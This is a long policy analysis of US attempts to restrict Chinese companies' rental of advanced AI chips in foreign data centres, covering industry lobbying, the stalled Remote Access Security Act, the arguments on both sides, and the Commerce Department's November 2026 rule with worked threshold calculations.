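*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has even less to do with chip rental. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO presents this as spending on AI policy in general, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before the current Congress, and doesn't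 separate out chip sales or chip rental.

The combined total of $7.5 million also includes spending by companies that disagree with each other, so some of it probably paid for lobbying on opposite sides. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight than others. On chips, Anthropic has publicly called for strict export controls, while Nvidia has fought them.

### Evidence that lobbying made a difference

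Members approved the proposal almost unanimously whenever they voted on it, but it stalled wherever one person or a small group could block it by not acting. Lobbying would explain this pattern. Companies that oppose a popular bill have good reason to approach those people privately, since asking members to vote against it publicly would probably fail.

Representative Smith described this kind of pressure to AP, saying companies "flood certain members on strategic committees" with money, including donations from political action committees. His claim is specific enough to check against donation records, but he was talking about his own bills on surveillance technology and named nobody. Wyden was closer to the events, as a sponsor of the September 2025 amendment, but his remark about the companies' "big wallet" covers slow progress in general. He said the money was behind the lack of progress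 "as much as anything", which allows for other causes.

The timing suggests that lobbying may have helped keep Lawler's amendment from a vote in September 2025. ITI addressed its letter to the Speaker's office on 8 September. The next day, the House Rules Committee published its list of permitted amendments, which probably did not include Lawler's. In the same quarter, Nvidia tripled its lobbying spending to $1.9 million and AMD raised its spending from $1.1 million to $1.5 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

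It would be easy to make too much of this.

The committee had more than 1,100 amendments to sort through and had presumably settled most of its list before the letter arrived. In January 2026 the House passed Lawler's bill in the wording he had filed on 2 September, so ITI's request for more precise limits did not change that text. Nvidia's extra spending also came while it was negotiating over selling chips to China, and Axios reports that AI companies lobbied the White House and government departments as well as Congress that quarter.

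The best comparison is the GAIN AI Act, because it faced many of the same opponents in the same defence bill. It got further than the rental amendment and into the Senate's package, but negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. On the day that story appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, as a photograph published by NOTUS shows. The committee received S. 3519 two weeks later.

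The GAIN episode makes it quite believable that chip companies could keep a rental measure out of a defence bill. It doesn't show that they did, because GAIN threatened Nvidia's sales much more directly than a rental measure would, and Nvidia named GAIN in its report. Press accounts at the time also reported that the White House urged lawmakers to drop GAIN, so Nvidia had a powerful ally even in that case.

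### Other reasons the bills could have stalled

Fewer than one in fifty of the bills introduced in the 2023–24 Congress became law, and many of those that failed had passed the House easily. A crowded calendar is enough to explain why H.R. 8152 failed, since it reached the Senate shortly before an election. It is a much weaker explanation for 2026, when the Senate had the House bill for almost 11 months.

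The delay was more likely because chip rental falls under the Banking Committee, which spends most of its time on banks, housing and financial markets. At the start of 2026 its chairman had other priorities, and the committee was trying to finish a large bill on cryptocurrency. Using the defence bill only partly avoids this problem, because that bill's managers normally want the responsible committee to agree before they accept an amendment.

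Relations with China are another possible explanation. The Wire China (2025) reported in September that current and former Commerce officials thought export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations. Specialists had left, and work on a long-term strategy for AI chips had slowed. Republican leaders in Congress might reasonably have hesitated to send the president a bill aimed at Chinese companies just before he met Xi Jinping. This can't explain the failure in 2024, under President Biden. It also doesn't fit well with the House passing the bill in January 2026 despite the trade truce.

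The administration's own policy probably mattered at least as much as the talks. President Trump approved some chip sales to China and wanted the rest of the world to run on American hardware. The White House could slow the rental bill without opposing it, because a Republican chairman has little reason to hurry a bill that his president hasn't asked for. Nvidia worked hard to persuade Trump to take this view, so lobbying could have affected the bill through the White House even if no lobbyist mentioned it to a senator.

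The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule depended heavily on who was in office. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule, but the Biden administration issued it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). An Nvidia executive said at the time that the company looked forward to returning to Trump's policies. Four months later the Trump administration, which was already inclined to agree with the companies, dropped the rule.

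The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule also makes it hard to believe that the industry had a veto. The rule restricted much of the rental trade only weeks after a quarter of unusually heavy lobbying. The Megaspeed affair had changed the politics by then, so this doesn't prove that earlier lobbying was ineffective. But it suggests that the industry could win only while the administration was willing to leave rental alone.

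Some senators may also have had honest doubts about the text. ITI wanted tighter definitions, while IAPS wanted a broader one. A chairman could put off a vote until the House and Senate versions matched, and an outsider could not tell whether he agreed with the companies' argument or was doing them a favour.

### What political scientists have found

The largest study of the question, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), found that money predicts surprisingly little. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had recently worked on, which gave them 98 issues. This sample included obscure issues where nothing happened, which a sample from newspapers would have missed. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues across two Congresses, at the end of the Clinton presidency and the start of George W. Bush's.

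About 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied ended with no change in policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Defenders of existing policy had the main advantage, because they needed to block a proposal at only one stage to stop it.

Given those figures, it would not be surprising if a rental bill failed even without any company objecting. But the study doesn't rule out that the industry's lobbying mattered. Baumgartner and his colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so a group that has what it wants may not need to outspend its opponents. Cloud companies were defending an interpretation of export law that had favoured them since 2009, which is easier than winning a change.

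In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay used 1980s interviews with lobbyists to estimate that it took about 3.5 lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. The data are old, and an average over many proposals is weak evidence about the rental bill, which hardly anyone in Congress opposed.

The rental bill, the Remote Access Security Act, stalled in committee, a stage Geoffrey Lorenz studied in *Prioritized Interests* (2020). He examined lobbying positions on more than 4,700 bills and found that committees were more likely to take up those whose supporters came from many different kinds of interest. The number of supporters and their campaign donations didn't have the same effect. The Act's organised support came mainly from national security and AI policy groups. This narrow base may have made the bill a low priority for the committee, even without lobbying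 by opponents.

Companies can have reason to keep spending heavily on lobbying even if it has very little influence over any one bill. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang found that lobbying on energy legislation changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but that the average return on the money was over 130%. The same reasoning applies to chips. Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to South-East Asia in under two years. If lobbying reduced the risk of losing sales on that scale by one percentage point, it would protect $30 million of expected revenue, far more than Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in early 2026.

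The failures themselves are only weak evidence of effective lobbying. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bill like this has an 80% chance of failing when nobody lobbies effectively against it and a 95% chance when somebody does. Its failure then multiplies the odds that somebody lobbied effectively by 95/80, or about 1.2. Four independent failures would roughly double the odds. These four weren't independent, because they involved similar texts and many of the same leaders, so they should raise the odds by less than that.

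### Evidence that would settle the question

Documents from the offices that controlled the schedule would help most in establishing whether lobbying stopped the bills. An email in which a chairman's staff postponed a vote after a company objected would be strong evidence that lobbying worked in that case. So would a record of who refused to accept the McCormick–Wyden amendment, and on whose advice. A White House request to hold the bill during the trade talks would suggest that lobbying was not the cause, unless a company had asked the White House to make it.

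Such papers are hard to get because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. It does apply to the Commerce Department, which Nvidia listed among the bodies it contacted, so reporters could request the department's correspondence with companies about H.R. 2683. They could also check Smith's claim about strategic committees against donation records, although companies also give to members who already agree with them.

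Researchers could also compare the rental bill with other export control bills that the House sent to the Banking Committee in the same years. Lobbying would look much more important if the bills that industry opposed stalled while the others advanced. If nearly all stalled, the committee itself would be the better explanation.

Teter testified to Congress behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. A transcript could show what Nvidia asked officials and lawmakers to do, but it will cover the rental bills only if someone asked him about them.

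## The arguments for and against restricting rental

A full account of the lobbying would not settle whether rental should be restricted. People who want to keep advanced AI chips out of China disagree about this, and some of the best arguments for allowing rental come from supporters of the ban on sales. Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment, which sets out both sides, is the most useful guide to the debate before the November 2026 rule.

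### Renting compared with buying

The simplest argument for restriction is that renting an advanced chip gives a developer the same calculations as buying one, so a ban on sales loses much of its point if anyone can rent. Senator Dave McCormick argued in a statement from his office that possession and remote access should "face equivalent scrutiny" when national security is at risk. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an early 2026 memo from the Californian think tank IST, describes the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the chips themselves.

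The usual reply is that a supplier can end a rental but can't take back a chip it has sold. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) bases a policy on this difference. Cloud companies would keep the chips, check who their customers were, and cut off access if relations with China got worse. Every renewal would be a chance to negotiate. Renting would also bring in revenue twice, first when the chip maker sells to the cloud company and again when the cloud company charges rent. An article in Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that selling chips won't keep China dependent on American technology for long, so renting out computing power would give Washington more lasting leverage.

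This is a good argument for renting instead of selling, but a much weaker defence of the rental market that existed. RAND's plan needs checks on customers, and in the spring of 2026 American providers still had no binding duty to verify who their customers were, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The plan also calls for American companies to hold the chips, but INF Tech rented from an Indonesian company and Tencent from a Japanese one. Renewals give little leverage over a tenant with a contract of five to seven years, and cutting off access doesn't recover a model the tenant has already downloaded. The US government also can't order a cut-off without the legal power to do so, which supporters of the bills wanted to give it.

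Tan makes a more cautious version of the argument, in which Washington can use a rental cutoff as leverage only once. If it acts too early, it gives up a future threat for a small immediate gain. "Only once" is too strong, because the government has tightened and loosened its chip controls several times. But it can take Chinese companies by surprise only once, and after that they will plan around the risk. Waiting also has a drawback. Tan notes that American leverage is already shrinking because Beijing is making its technology companies use more Chinese chips.

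A ban on sales still limits some military uses of the chips even when rental is legal. Tan writes that autonomous weapons and some battlefield systems need chips where they operate, so they can't rely on a distant data centre. Training a model and analysing intelligence can be done remotely.

### How much the computing power matters

Restricting rental would achieve little if Chinese developers could easily do without the chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that the computing power China will own in 2026 is less than 5% of America's. King's best guess is that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s, with an upper bound of about 9 million, but King stresses that the true amount is unknown. Renting 670,000 would increase the total available to them by more than 60%, which implies that they own the equivalent of roughly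 1.1 million. IAPS gives a similar percentage but takes it from King.

If the best guess is right, rental matters a great deal to Chinese developers but barely reduces America's overall lead. Even with the rented chips, China would have less than about 8% of the American total. But a developer can train a leading model with a small part of a country's chips if they are in one place and wired together. A large rental provides such a cluster, so the national totals probably understate its value.

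Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips rather than money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training had used less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

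Developers have some reason to exaggerate. It is less embarrassing to blame a weaker model on a shortage of chips than on a shortage of ideas, and doing so may help them get government support. DeepSeek's statement is the most convincing of the three because it ties a specific weakness to a specific cause. None of the developers quantified how much better their models would be with more chips.

Kimi K3 came close to the newest American systems, which seems to suggest that computing power holds Chinese developers back less than they say. That would follow if Moonshot trained K3 on a modest number of chips, but it is unclear what hardware the company used. If it rented Blackwell chips, K3 is a good example of what supporters of restriction are worried about.

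Both sides also make commercial arguments. According to Tan, supporters of controls say that rental lets Chinese companies catch up with American AI developers sooner and more cheaply, and then compete with them for customers worldwide. Nvidia says that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Both claims could be true, because they are about different companies' profits. Nvidia gets paid for a chip that Alibaba rents whether or not Alibaba's model later takes business from OpenAI.

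### What a provider can see

The security argument is that a tenant can use rented chips for military, surveillance or hacking work without the provider noticing. CSET based the broadest of its possible controls on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. If the risk of diversion is high for any advanced technology, it makes sense to restrict every user in China, since nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the Chinese military was "aggressively" seeking American chips.

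There is much less public evidence that the military rents restricted chips. One of the more relevant cases is iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. It rented A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. This shows that a sanctioned company could get around the ban by renting, but it doesn't show what iFlytek ran on the chips. The Chinese armed forces also have an obvious reason to keep secret work off foreign companies' servers. They wouldn't need to rent chips if they could use a model that a civilian company had trained on rented ones and brought back to China.

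How much the provider could notice is partly a technical question. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud companies can learn from information they mostly already have, such as billing records and basic data on how hard the hardware is working. It concluded that a provider could probably verify a large customer's identity, distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and estimate how many operations a job used. The provider couldn't verify what data the customer was training on without looking at the customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from routine hardware readings alone.

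A provider could therefore have worked out that INF Tech was training a model on 2,300 chips, but not whether the model was meant for banks or the police. The supporters of restriction are right on the point that matters most for security. The same evidence supports SIIA's objection to rules that depend on what customers are building, but it doesn't support an objection to rules based on who customers are or how much computing power they use.

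Tan suggests that rental may benefit American intelligence, because the government's surveillance powers over American cloud providers might let it see what Chinese developers are doing. A ban would end any such access.

The value of this intelligence is hard to judge from outside. Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres in other countries partly to avoid American surveillance, so the US may learn little, especially when the provider isn't American. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* points out that Shenzhen University's rental came to light only because Reuters journalists went through procurement documents. That suggests the government wasn't watching closely, though an intelligence agency that knew about the rental would be unlikely to announce it. Tan thinks Congress should weigh the intelligence value before it restricts access, and it could do so in a classified briefing.

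### Whether Huawei would gain

Technology companies mainly warn that restrictions would help their Chinese competitors. In its September 2025 letter, ITI told congressional leaders that badly drawn rules would push other countries towards Chinese chips, clouds and models. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that blocking sales of American chips to China would lead it to put more effort into its own. If rental were restricted, both the Chinese tenants and the data centres that serve them might switch to Chinese chips.

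Chinese companies would struggle to replace the lost capacity quickly. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative John Moolenaar wrote that the department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year (House Select Committee on China, 2025). ITI told Congress two weeks later that China was "tripling production capacity", although the news report it cited was about an attempt to triple output. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, is somewhat weaker than an H100. Even if Huawei tripled its production to 600,000 chips a year, a whole year's output would provide less computing power than King thinks Chinese companies rent, and other Chinese customers would also want those chips.

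According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, Chinese chip makers can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, or advanced packaging, which joins the two. Money alone won't fix these shortages soon.

Quality is a problem too, at least for training. Moolenaar cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, under pressure from the authorities, had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips but failed because of persistent technical faults. He concluded that Chinese developers would have no good alternative to American chips "for the foreseeable future". One company's failure is not enough evidence for that conclusion, and Chinese hardware and software have had more than a year to improve since then.

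Running a finished model is easier than training one. Perry World House notes that Chinese officials have reportedly told AI labs to run models on domestic chips, while considering whether to allow the labs Nvidia H200s for advanced research. A developer that lost its rented chips could therefore move its chatbots onto Huawei hardware and use the Nvidia chips it owns for training. It would recover some of the lost capacity, but probably not most of it.

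It is less clear whether restricting rental would speed up China's own chip industry. IST observed that the decision to sell H200s to China didn't seem to be slowing Beijing's push for home-grown technology. Beijing had also told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. If American sales don't weaken that effort, rental probably doesn't either, so ending rental might not strengthen it much. But Huawei would still gain something from the extra users, because developers who have to train on its chips will find the faults and help to fix them.

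The second group, data centre operators outside China, can't easily switch yet because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export. Tan expects switching by this group to matter more later. Analysts predict that the South-East Asian market for data centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. An operator that built its business on Chinese tenants would also have an unusually strong reason to switch, because under a strict rule it would lose those tenants if it stayed with American chips. Tencent's contract, for example, is worth $1.2 billion. Advanced chips are scarce, so operators should be able to find other customers, but the rush to sell Nvidia chips in November 2026 suggests that some couldn't easily do so.

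### Privacy and the burden of identity checks

To restrict particular customers, providers must know who their customers are. In April 2024, eleven trade associations objected to a Commerce Department proposal to require identity checks for foreign users of American clouds. They argued in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024) that criminals would give false details, while honest customers would have to hand over personal information and might switch to other providers. They were particularly concerned about the European Union, where the checks could disrupt the agreement that allows companies to send personal data to the United States.

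*Closing the Remote Access Loop* answers the privacy objection by comparing cloud providers to banks, which must verify their customers and report suspicious activity. A cloud provider would likewise report who its customer was without opening the customer's files. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows the limits of such checks, since people still launder money through shell companies.

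The objections are strongest against a rule that covers every customer. A hacker who wants a few servers for a week can use a stolen identity, and checking millions of small accounts to catch them is expensive. A company that wants thousands of AI chips has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars or more, so the provider has the time and money to investigate it. Heim and colleagues suggest applying safety rules only to customers who use large amounts of computing power, which would exempt nearly all of a cloud company's customers.

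The associations also asked the department to require reports on large AI models only for customers from countries of concern. This would reduce the number of reports but not identity checks, because a provider would still have to confirm that a German company is German before exempting it. In June 2026, the House Select Committee on China announced a bill meant to solve a separate problem, the legal risk of disclosing customers' records.

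### Partner countries and retaliation

Rules on foreign data centres would take business away from partner countries and extend American authority over facilities on their soil. Tan expects the strongest objections from South-East Asia and says that foreign governments have already pushed back against the Remote Access Security Act, without naming any. Associations representing Japanese electronics companies and German industry were among the business groups that objected to a rule in the 2024 letter. That rule would have applied mainly to American providers, so one covering Indonesian or Malaysian providers would go further.

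Governments may differ on this. Singapore's prime minister said during the Megaspeed affair that he didn't want companies to use his country to get around American controls. But a government could support action against smugglers and still resent having to enforce Washington's views on which legal customers a local company may serve.

China could also retaliate. It responded to American tariffs and the 2025 restrictions on majority-owned subsidiaries with sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. It suspended those controls only under the trade truce. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. The risk of retaliation is serious whether or not restricting rental would work. Supporters can reply that China could make the same threat against any export control, so giving in to it would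 rule out the ban on chip sales as well.

### Designs between a ban and a free market

Most of these objections weaken if the government restricts only some rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS decide which ones to restrict. The table applies five possible rules to the two best-known rentals, assuming each rule also binds foreign providers.

| Design | INF Tech (about 2,300 Blackwell chips) | Tencent (15,000 B200 chips) | Main gap |
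|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Government can learn the tenant's name | Government can learn the tenant's name | Hidden owners and users |
| Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Report after about 16 months of training | Report after about three months of training | Smaller models and uses other than training |
| Licence for rentals above 10,000 chips | No licence needed | Licence needed | Several smaller rentals |
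| Licence for companies on the Entity List | No licence needed | No licence needed | Unlisted Chinese companies |
| Limit on the power of each chip | Rental forbidden | Rental forbidden | Large numbers of weaker chips |

**Customer identification** would give the government information but would not block any rentals. It would have told the government about INF Tech's rental before newspapers reported it. It works less well when the customer on the contract may not be the user. A check on RiCloud's Taiwanese lessee would have confirmed that it used to import whisky, but not who would use the servers.

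The effect of **reporting large training runs** depends heavily on the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set it at 10^26 operations. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, INF Tech's chips would together perform about 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second and take some 500 days to reach the threshold. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in less than three weeks. V3 would therefore have gone unreported, since it used only about a thirtieth of the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more Chinese models, but also many more ordinary customers.

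**Size thresholds** have a similar weakness, because a customer can rent from several providers and stay below the limit with each. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report in a standard form so that a regulator can add the figures together. This works only if all the important providers take part, including those outside the United States. Tan suggests combining strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates with an audit when a tenant passes a set amount of computing power. BIS could then save its closest licence review for clusters big enough to train a leading model.

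This would help with another problem, the agency's small staff. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS's resources strained by its work on hardware exports alone. ITI, which opposed new controls, supported a $122 million increase in the agency's budget. Rentals need more continuous attention than shipments because the tenant, the workload and the number of chips can change after BIS approves the contract. Providers would do much of this work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) told clients to expect customer verification and records of individual transactions.

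**Requiring licences for named users** is the easiest rule for a provider, which only has to check its customers against a list. It would have stopped iFlytek from renting in its own name. But neither INF Tech nor Tencent is on the Entity List, and a listed company can try to rent through one that isn't.

In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed limiting the power of the American chips that Chinese customers could buy or rent. The chips could be only slightly better than the best that China makes in quantity, and the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. Cloud providers would check identities, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. The proposal is more moderate than one might expect from an original cosponsor of Lawler's bill, and it gives weight to the industry's argument about dependence.

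Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His total would include chips that China makes or buys, but not those it rents. By King's estimate, China's own chips come to less than 5% of the American total, so it could double its holdings without reaching the limit and then rent more.

Each of these designs also needs to define rental. IAPS warns that customers covered by McCormick's bill could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies the data and instructions. IAPS wants the law to include such platforms.

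## The Commerce Department rule of November 2026

BIS chose a mixture of these designs. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The size limit is about 760 H100s, far below 10,000 chips. BIS made the rule by regulation under its existing powers.

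### How the rule came about

The rule appeared the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

Officials had planned the rule before the scandal. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that they were completing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the finished document is 132 pages long. It amends ten parts of the export regulations. Officials could hardly have written all that in a week, so the scandal probably affected the release date more than the contents.

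In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Departments often comment on each other's rules, but an agency rarely credits another department with writing one of its own.

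BIS gave no reason for the wording. Two cabinet members were quarrelling at the time, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

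CBS News reported that Nvidia's general counsel was in frequent contact with officials including Lutnick, but the rule came from two other offices. The industry may have had more influence at Commerce than elsewhere. The evidence for this is weak, because Nvidia's lobbying report for early 2026 also lists the Treasury and the National Security Council among the bodies it contacted.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that trade talks with China ruled out any restriction on rental. BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

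The rule took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it, although AP wrote that it took effect immediately. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments. BIS used its ECRA exemption from the usual duty to publish a draft first. The 60-day comment period closes on 19 January 2027 because the sixtieth day is a federal holiday.

### What section 744.24 requires

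The central provision, a new section of the regulations numbered 744.24, controls the "end use" of chips, meaning how they will be used after they arrive. It covers chips that already needed a licence for China, servers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is exempt.

Anyone who exports the chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data centre that will serve the customers in question above the limit. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including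 any direct or indirect ownership. A server maker such as Aivres therefore has good reason to ask an operator such as Indosat who its tenants will be.

These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in those countries. A data centre in Malaysia, Japan or France is covered if its tenants are Chinese, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

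The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) notes that BIS has used the same test for sales since November 2023. The new rule extends it from companies that receive chips to companies that use them remotely, and BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

Several provisions close off obvious ways around the rule:

- **Resellers.** The rule covers direct and indirect access, and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. An operator can't avoid it by renting to a middleman if it knows who the final user is.
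- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds together the computing power at sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single whole. Splitting a large contract between two connected buildings therefore doesn't help.
- **Later changes of use.** An operator that buys chips for local customers and afterwards gives a Chinese company access above the limit needs a licence for the change. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.
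- **Foreign-made products.** US export rules usually ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value. Morrison Foerster point out that section 744.24 has no such *de minimis* allowance, so putting American chips into a foreign server doesn't free them from the rule.

The rule makes one large exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same security threat. The exception applies only if the customer uses the access exclusively for this purpose, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and it comes with reporting requirements. It matters a lot to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations.

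It is also difficult to police, because a provider can't easily tell what a customer's model is for. BIS avoided this problem in the rest of the rule by looking at who the customer is and how much it rents.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule isn't a ban, because BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. The text allows BIS to approve most of them or almost none.

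### The threshold in numbers

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US chip rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results. Because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster than 16-bit arithmetic, multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it does simpler arithmetic.

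Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers. The speed used under the US rules is the one without the shortcut, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying this by eight gives 15,832 TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit.

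The same calculation for other Nvidia chips looks like this:

| Chip | Peak speed without sparsity (trillions of operations a second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 (8-bit) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 | 5,000 (8-bit) | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 223 |

Each GB200 rack holds 72 of these chips, so an operator exceeds the limit with its fifth rack. Nvidia sells servers with eight B300 chips each, and an operator exceeds the limit with its 28th server.

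All the big rentals journalists have uncovered would be well above the limit. INF Tech's 2,304 chips come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, come to 540 million, or 45 times the limit. Even the 4,000 older A100s that a research institute in Suzhou wanted would come to about 20 million.

A tenant renting 757 H100s, which is below the limit, could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in a little over four months if it got 40% of the chips' peak speed at 16-bit precision. V3 was a leading open model at the end of 2024, but frontier developers have moved far beyond it. The threshold therefore seems reasonable if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most powerful models on rented chips, but it is much too high to stop them from training useful ones.

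TPP measures chips' speed, not how long a customer uses them. A customer could rent 757 H100s for five years without exceeding the limit, while another that needed 800 for a week would exceed it. A limit on total computation would treat them more sensibly, but the supplier would have to predict how long a tenant would stay. The B300's high TPP rating comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for running finished models. As a result, a tenant that trains at 16 bits would get about a third less computing power from 222 B300s than from 300 GB200s, although both quantities fall just within the limit.

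It is less clear whose rentals BIS will add up. The introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If a data centre has ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each, no single tenant comes near the limit, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster say the threshold and the method for adding up rentals are key issues for industry to comment on. They also suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

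### Why BIS didn't need a new law

Since 2009, BIS has treated cloud computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, and the rule leaves that position mostly in place. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule doesn't "entirely upend" the position but "materially narrows" it.

BIS managed this by regulating an earlier step in the transaction. An engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Indonesia still isn't exporting anything, but shipping the server to Indonesia is an export. BIS now regulates that export according to who will use the server. If INF Tech's deal happened today, INF Tech wouldn't need a licence, but it couldn't rent the racks unless Aivres had a licence to ship them.

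BIS clearly has the authority to put conditions on new shipments, because they are exports. Senator McCormick claimed that BIS lacked authority over access to the chips, and section 744.24 doesn't test that claim.

The provision on later changes of use is harder to defend because the chips don't move, so BIS has to treat a new tenant as an in-country transfer. That reading would be absurd if it applied to every new cloud account. BIS made it much more practical by limiting it to large rentals by companies from certain countries, but the limit doesn't make the reading more clearly correct.

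The rule is weakest on rentals that began before it. If a data centre keeps serving the same Chinese tenant with the same chips, it is hard to identify any export or transfer that would need a licence. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with restrictions on future exports instead of saying that they will be breaking the law. The threat could be just as effective for an operator that needs new chips every year or two.

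BIS also made claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The operators have a good case, because most of the exports to South-East Asia needed no licence and BIS had told the industry for years that its rules didn't cover computing capacity. When BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies in May 2026, it didn't tell data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments*.

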